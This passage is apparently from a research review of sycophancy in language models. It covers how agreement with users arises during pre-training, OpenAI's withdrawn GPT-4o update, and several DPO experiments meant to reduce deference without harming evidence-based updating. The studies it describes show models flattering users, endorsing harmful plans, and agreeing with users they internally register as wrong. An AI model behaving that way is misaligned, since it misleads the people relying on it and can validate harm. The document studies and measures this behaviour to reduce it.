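Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint had to defend the same position. In one example, someone has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, the prewritten answer is that this was wrong, and the user replies that it was acceptable. Huang and Cai measure how often the model changes its verdict after such a reply and subtract how often it does so after a neutral remark. Neither Blank and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues used this control. The correction can be large. At the end of OLMo 3's first pre-training stage, the model had a 46% chance of changing its verdict after the neutral remark.

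In most lineages, models already deferred to users before post-training began. In OLMo 3, the extra answer changes caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of a late pre-training stage that introduced instruction-style data. Post-training then lowered the effect in the Instruct model and raised it in the reasoning model, in each case by about 15 points or less. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' view that much of the sycophancy arises before preference training. It is also compatible with the rise that Blank and colleagues found, because a model can become less sycophantic during SFT and then partly rebound during DPO, and sycophancy may behave differently on moral verdicts than on facts.

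Huang and Cai also measured how well earlier checkpoints predict which individual questions a released model gives way on. Their score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure add no predictive information beyond its unpressured answers. For OLMo 3, pre-training checkpoints scored at most 0.15. On the Instruct route, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. On the reasoning route, they scored 0.89 and 0.91.

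The DPO checkpoint is bound to resemble the final one closely because it comes just before it. The 0.53 is more informative, since it shows that a good part of the Instruct model's pattern was still missing after SFT. DPO can therefore change where a model gives in to users even if it hardly changes how often, and average scores like those in the nine comparisons would not show this. The reasoning model already had most of its pattern after SFT.

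### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In a first statement, quoted on OpenAI's community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

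OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI trained such updates with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

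The GPT-4o case supports the view that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic. It also implies that other rewards can hold sycophancy down, so the effect of preference training depends on what it rewards. The case doesn't conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, who compared models before and after a whole training stage. Both the old and the new version of GPT-4o had been through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI blamed a change in the mixture of rewards.

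The episode is only indirect evidence about DPO. OpenAI's account describes reinforcement learning and doesn't mention DPO, and a thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no sycophancy scores for versions with and without the new reward. A model trained with DPO on pairs built from the same ratings could learn the same bias, but the account reports no test of this.

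The failure of OpenAI's checks is more directly relevant to developers who use DPO. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. Asking users which model they prefer is a poor way to find out whether training on their preferred answers has made a model too agreeable, because both sets of preferences can have the same bias.

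## Intervention experiments: using DPO to reduce sycophancy

DPO trains a model towards the answers labelled as preferred, so developers can try to reduce sycophancy by building pairs in which the preferred answer corrects the user. Models trained this way usually gave in to users less often. Whether they still agreed with users who were right depended on what else the dataset contained.

### Pairs in both directions

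In the simplest design, the user states a belief and asks for confirmation. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey built two pairs from each trivia question, one with a mistaken user and one with a user who is right. For a question about Australia's capital, they might read:

| User's message | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. Am I correct? | No, the capital is Canberra. | Yes, you are correct. |
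| I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra. Am I correct? | Yes, you are correct. | No, the capital is Sydney. |

The chosen answer in the first row is true and disagrees with the user, so the model can't learn from that pair alone which of the two the label rewards. Suppose an answer's implicit reward is t if it is true, plus a if it agrees with the user, and both start at zero. The margin is t − a on the first pair and t + a on the second. Training on the first pair alone raises t and lowers a by the same amount, say to 1 and −1. The margin is then 2 when the user is mistaken, but still 0 when the user is right.

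A real network may learn to say "No" faster than it learns to check facts. If t, the weight on truth, is 1 and a, the weight on agreement, is −2, the margin for agreeing with users who are right is t + a = −1. At beta = 0.1, this divides the odds of agreeing with them by about 22,000. If the training data has equal numbers of pairs where the user is right and pairs where the user is wrong, their effects on a cancel at the start, and only t grows.

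The opposite mistake in the training data can make a model more sycophantic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes data from Azarbal and colleagues in which users give the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Models trained on this data also confirmed wrong answers. They were not trained with DPO, but the data had the same ambiguity.

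*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for excessive scepticism on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. Models trained only to distrust users' suggestions tended to reject true ones too. When asked to reason step by step, Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of valid corrections, its highest rate, but resisted false suggestions poorly.

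Building both kinds of pair requires knowing which users are right, as does the agreement penalty in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. An answer key is enough for trivia. In *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2025) also used preference data that teaches a model to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

### The balanced trivia experiment

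Pandey trained two small chat models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, on 1,000 balanced pairs from the TriviaQA question set, with beta at 0.1. A control run used the same prompts but shuffled the labels, so the model received as many updates but had no consistent preference to learn.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with mistaken users, before | 28% | 52% |
| Agrees with mistaken users, after | 2% | 28% |
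| Probe score, before | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score, after | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score, shuffled labels | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Pandey trained a linear probe to detect from the model's activations when a user's stated belief is false, then tested it on true and false statements that involved no user. The probe's score is the probability that it rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DPO training changed this score by less than 0.03 in both models, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

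DPO therefore changed how often the models agreed without removing the internal signal that the user was wrong. Pandey infers that the models had registered the error all along and agreed anyway. A separate test supports this. Silencing a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, raised Gemma's agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. (The 28% here is an untrained rate from a different set of prompts.)

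It is not very surprising that the signal survived. A model can fit balanced pairs only if it can tell when users are right and when they are wrong, so this training rewards keeping that ability. Training on corrections alone would have been a harder test of whether the signal survives. Pandey also warns that a prompt could reactivate the old tendency to agree and undo the improvement, but didn't test this.

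The paper reports the shuffled-label run's probe scores but not its sycophancy rate. It also doesn't report how often the trained models agreed with users who were right, which is the behaviour the second kind of pair should protect. The held-out set had only 100 prompts, half of them from mistaken users. If the rates come from those 50, the 2% is a single reply, but a fall from 52% to 28% would still be too large to attribute to chance.

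Pandey also tested Zephyr, a DPO-trained Mistral model, and found it 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral 7B. Zephyr's SFT stage may account for some of that increase, but DPO's effect on agreement clearly varies.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

In the trivia experiment, the user states a belief before the model has answered. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, by Ma, Zou and colleagues, covers the case where the model has already answered and the user objects. It measures two behaviours separately:

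- **Yielding** is changing a correct answer to a wrong one after the user writes "I think the answer is…", names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
- **Updating** is changing a wrong answer to the correct one after seeing a note that supports it. The note appears once as a reference and once as the user's own claim.

The four datasets were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (multiple-choice maths problems). The table shows the average rates for the four models before training.

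| | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models gave less weight to a note as evidence when the user presented it as their own claim. This fault is odd in supposedly sycophantic models, which deferred to users' assertions even when no evidence supported them.

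Ma and colleagues built DPO pairs from each model's own behaviour. Anti-pressure pairs favour keeping a correct answer under pressure from the user, and updating pairs favour changing a wrong answer when the model receives evidence. They trained each model on anti-pressure pairs, on updating pairs and on both together. These are the changes for Llama 3.1, in percentage points. Each updating column gives the result for the reference note first, then for the user's claim.

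| | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training reduced updating by more than it reduced yielding. On PopQA, it increased updating and reduced yielding, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training only on updating pairs could also increase yielding. On AQuA, it raised Llama 3.1's updating on reference notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7 points.

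Across all models and datasets, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but updating got worse on at least one measure in nine of those 12. Joint training reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in ten of 16 cases. In seven of the 16, at least one measure improved while another got worse.

These counts include every decline, however small, as a trade-off. Gemma's only trade-off under joint training was a fall of 0.5 points in one of the two updating measures on EX-FEVER. The TruthfulQA test set has only about 120 questions, so Llama 3.1's 3-point fall there amounts to about two answers. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much better evidence of a trade-off.

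Even those are hard to interpret, because EX-FEVER has only two possible answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 reversed 91% of its correct answers there under pressure and 80% of its wrong ones when given evidence. A model that reversed its answer after any second message would look much the same. Some of the updating that was lost may therefore have been indiscriminate switching, in which case losing it matters little. Showing the models an irrelevant note would have distinguished such switching from a response to evidence, but none of the four test conditions does this.

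Joint training may also have fallen short because the training data was unbalanced. The combined dataset for Llama 3.1 had 336 anti-pressure pairs and 875 updating pairs, so nearly three quarters of it taught the model to change its answer. The datasets for both Llama models and Gemma had far more updating pairs than anti-pressure pairs. The paper includes no experiment with equal numbers of each.

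### The model that got worse

That imbalance can't explain Qwen3's results, since it had more anti-pressure pairs (1,006) than updating pairs (786). Qwen3 was the least sycophantic model at the start, and anti-pressure training increased its yielding on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Joint training met both aims on only one dataset, where yielding fell by 0.3 points.

As a control, Ma and colleagues also ran SFT on the chosen answers alone, with the same examples and optimiser settings. For Qwen3, this reduced yielding on three of the four datasets, by 0.3 to 6.8 points. Since the chosen answers were the same, the increase under DPO must come from something SFT lacks, either the push against rejected answers or the weighting by the reference model.

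One possible explanation is likelihood displacement, which made models refuse less in the earlier refusal experiment. Like those models, Qwen3 already behaved as intended most of the time. But the paper doesn't track the probabilities of the chosen answers, so this explanation is a guess.

In the other three models, SFT produced much the same trade-offs as DPO, so the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting evidence is not specific to DPO's loss.

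### Do the two behaviours share machinery?

Ma and colleagues propose that yielding and updating conflict because they rely on the same parts of the network. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to each behaviour. The top 50 neurons for the two behaviours overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average changes in activation for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated).

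This fits the trade-off, but the method probably exaggerates the overlap. Both measurements compare a conversation with a second user message to one without, so any effect that all second messages have on the network will appear in both. A neutral follow-up message would be a better baseline.

The conflict may also depend on how much a model can write before it commits to an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that an objection with no new information can help a model correct its mistakes if the model has room to reason. It also finds that the measured trade-off between resisting pressure and self-correction changes with the allowed reply length.

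Every note in these tests supported the correct answer. A model that always adopted the answer a note supported would get a perfect updating score, so a high score doesn't show that a model can distinguish good evidence from bad.

### Advice without an answer key

Trivia and maths have answer keys, but a quarrel with a flatmate does not. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, label pairs by asking whether everyone affected could accept the reply. They call the method PlurPO. For each request for advice:

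1. A frozen copy of the model lists people the situation affects and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten replies. Some answer the request directly, some take the viewpoint of an affected person, and some respond to a version of the story that the model has retold from another person's point of view.
3. The frozen copy plays each of the three people, plus the user, and accepts or vetoes each reply.
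4. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the chosen answer, and one that anybody vetoes becomes the rejected answer.

In their example, an academic asks whether to have AI write their conference reviews. The affected people are the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the academic's partner. A reply about putting self-care first might satisfy the user, but the authors and the chair would veto it. Without the mixture of viewpoints in the second step, a model that nearly always takes the user's side would produce few replies worth preferring.

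Training uses the Iterative RPO loss, which adds a reward for making the chosen answer likely. The whole process repeats three times. The main results cover four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses stated plans to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Clears Reddit posters whom the forum condemned | 75.0% | 34.1% |
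| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The first row counts only replies that take an explicit stance, which became much more common after training. The untrained Qwen3 8B took a stance in 15.7% of its replies about harmful plans and endorsed the plan in 52.3% of those, or about 8% of all replies. After training, it took a stance in 85.5% and endorsed the plan in 2.8% of those, or about 2.4% of all replies. Explicit endorsement therefore fell by about 95% among replies that took a stance, but by about 70% among all replies. Training had a larger effect on how often the model objected, which it now usually does where it used to avoid the issue.

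Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used plain DPO to train a model to avoid taking sides, and 96% of its replies about harmful plans were neutral. But when a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the reply validated his feelings and didn't address the cheating. The model's replies accepted users' assumptions and validated their emotions far more often than the PlurPO model's did.

### Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs

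Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied α, the weight on the extra term in the loss, for Qwen3 8B on general advice. Human advisers endorsed the user 52.7% of the time in this setting.

| α | Endorses the user | Replies as a character in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

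Plain DPO barely changed the model, which had endorsed users 82.6% of the time on another set of prompts. This is probably because many of the critical replies came from special instructions, so the model would rarely give them in response to the user's message alone. When the chosen reply is that rare, most of the shifted probability can go to other replies the model already favours, as in the earlier free-logit example. The extra term trains the model to imitate the chosen reply directly.

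Imitation would also explain the last column. At higher values of α, the model sometimes answered as one of the people in the story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. The model trained on harmful plans did this in 26.7% of replies, and an extra round of training against this behaviour reduced the share to 4.9%.

Plain DPO failed in another way when the labels came from people. For each prompt, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues preferred replies that took the same side as a human adviser. By the third pass, DPO ranked every training pair correctly and the loss had fallen to 0.0004, yet the model endorsed users in 89.4% of its explicit replies to new requests, no less than before. On harmful plans, where every label favoured criticism, the same method cut endorsement from 52.3% to 8.4%. Plain DPO could learn to criticise when that was always the preferred response, but it seems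 to have memorised the training pairs when the preferred side depended on the prompt.

### Did the model become too critical?

PlurPO did increase one kind of unfair criticism. When Reddit users had judged a poster not at fault, the trained Qwen3 condemned the poster more often than the untrained model did. Its verdicts still scored better overall on a measure that weights both wrongly condemning and wrongly clearing posters. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it condemned both people about as often as it cleared both, so its errors on that test weren't biased towards either verdict.

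Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether the simulated people veto every reply that supports the user. In the first round, they vetoed 85% of endorsing replies and 84% of critical ones. Since the two rates are nearly equal, it is unclear why endorsement fell. Critical replies may win more often within the prompts that yield usable pairs, since a prompt yields none if the simulated people accept all its replies or veto all of them. To check this, we would need to know how often the critical reply wins when one reply in a pair endorses the user and the other criticises them, which the paper doesn't report.

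The vetoes clearly matter. When the model only chose the reply it preferred from each pair, training didn't reduce endorsement on either general advice or harmful plans.

The method does not automatically stop training when the model's endorsement rate reaches the human rate. On general advice, endorsement fell from 83% after the first round to 70% after the second and 45% after the third. The developers chose the number of rounds and the value of α to match human advisers on separate prompts of the same type, so the close match there is partly a result of tuning. They reused those settings for Qwen3 on the other three datasets, so the results on those datasets are stronger evidence for the method. The other models needed new prompts and settings because, with the original ones, Llama 3.1's simulated people vetoed every reply, leaving no training data.

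### Small edits in clinical dialogue

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on Chinese-language dialogues for autism therapy, in which a model should not praise a child's wrong answer or follow the child off topic. To make each pair of replies, they took one from a therapy model and had GPT-4.1 turn it from sycophantic to good, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, which left 912 for training and 182 for testing.

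Their loss doubles the weight on the rejected answer's altered tokens and halves the weight on the tokens it shares with the chosen answer. In plain DPO, a shared opening cancels out. Here the chosen answer raises the opening's probability at full weight and the rejected answer lowers it at half weight, so the opening becomes more likely. The effect is similar to that of the extra term in PlurPO's loss, but milder.

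| Non-sycophantic replies, judged by an expert | Llama 3 Chinese 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on therapy dialogues | 60.4% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Then DPO | 79.7% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| Then TD-DPO | 89.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from DPO itself. The further gain for Qwen2.5 is nine replies out of 182, which could be due to chance. The side effects differ more clearly. Plain DPO nearly doubled the average length of Qwen2.5's replies, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and made them four times as repetitive, while TD-DPO kept them short. Plain DPO had reduced the probability of the token that ends an answer, as in the low-beta runs described earlier.

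All the therapy pairs involve a child who is wrong or evasive, so they can't show whether the model still confirms a correct answer. The experiment is weak evidence about sycophancy in general, but it shows that DPO can damage a model's writing while fixing the behaviour it targets.

### Transfer beyond the training format

All these experiments tested models on prompts that weren't in the training data, but few tested them on a different kind of prompt. Pandey used the same sentence template for training and testing, and never included a user objecting to the model's answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their four datasets and don't report how a model trained on one performs on another. Lai and colleagues present results on the dataset by Chen, Huang and Chen as evidence of transfer, but they first trained on 90% of that dataset.

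PlurPO's preference pairs built with Qwen3 8B also made Qwen3 32B less sycophantic on all four datasets. Reusing the pairs saves a lot of computation, but the two models come from the same family and were tested on the same types of request.

The clearest transfer to a new kind of message was unwanted. Training on anti-pressure pairs, which contain no evidence, made Llama 3.1 much less willing to accept evidence on two datasets. Blank and colleagues found a similar transfer in the other direction, where training on pairs with almost no pushback made Olmo 3 give in to pushback. DPO can therefore change behaviour well outside its training format, but no experiment here shows a targeted improvement spreading that far.

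To test whether one set of preference pairs can reduce several kinds of sycophancy, researchers could train a model on balanced trivia pairs and then measure whether it still gives way to objections, echoes political opinions and endorses bad plans. There is reason to doubt that this would fix all three, since Vennemeyer and colleagues could change agreement with false claims and praise for the user almost independently. Each test would also need to include users who are right.
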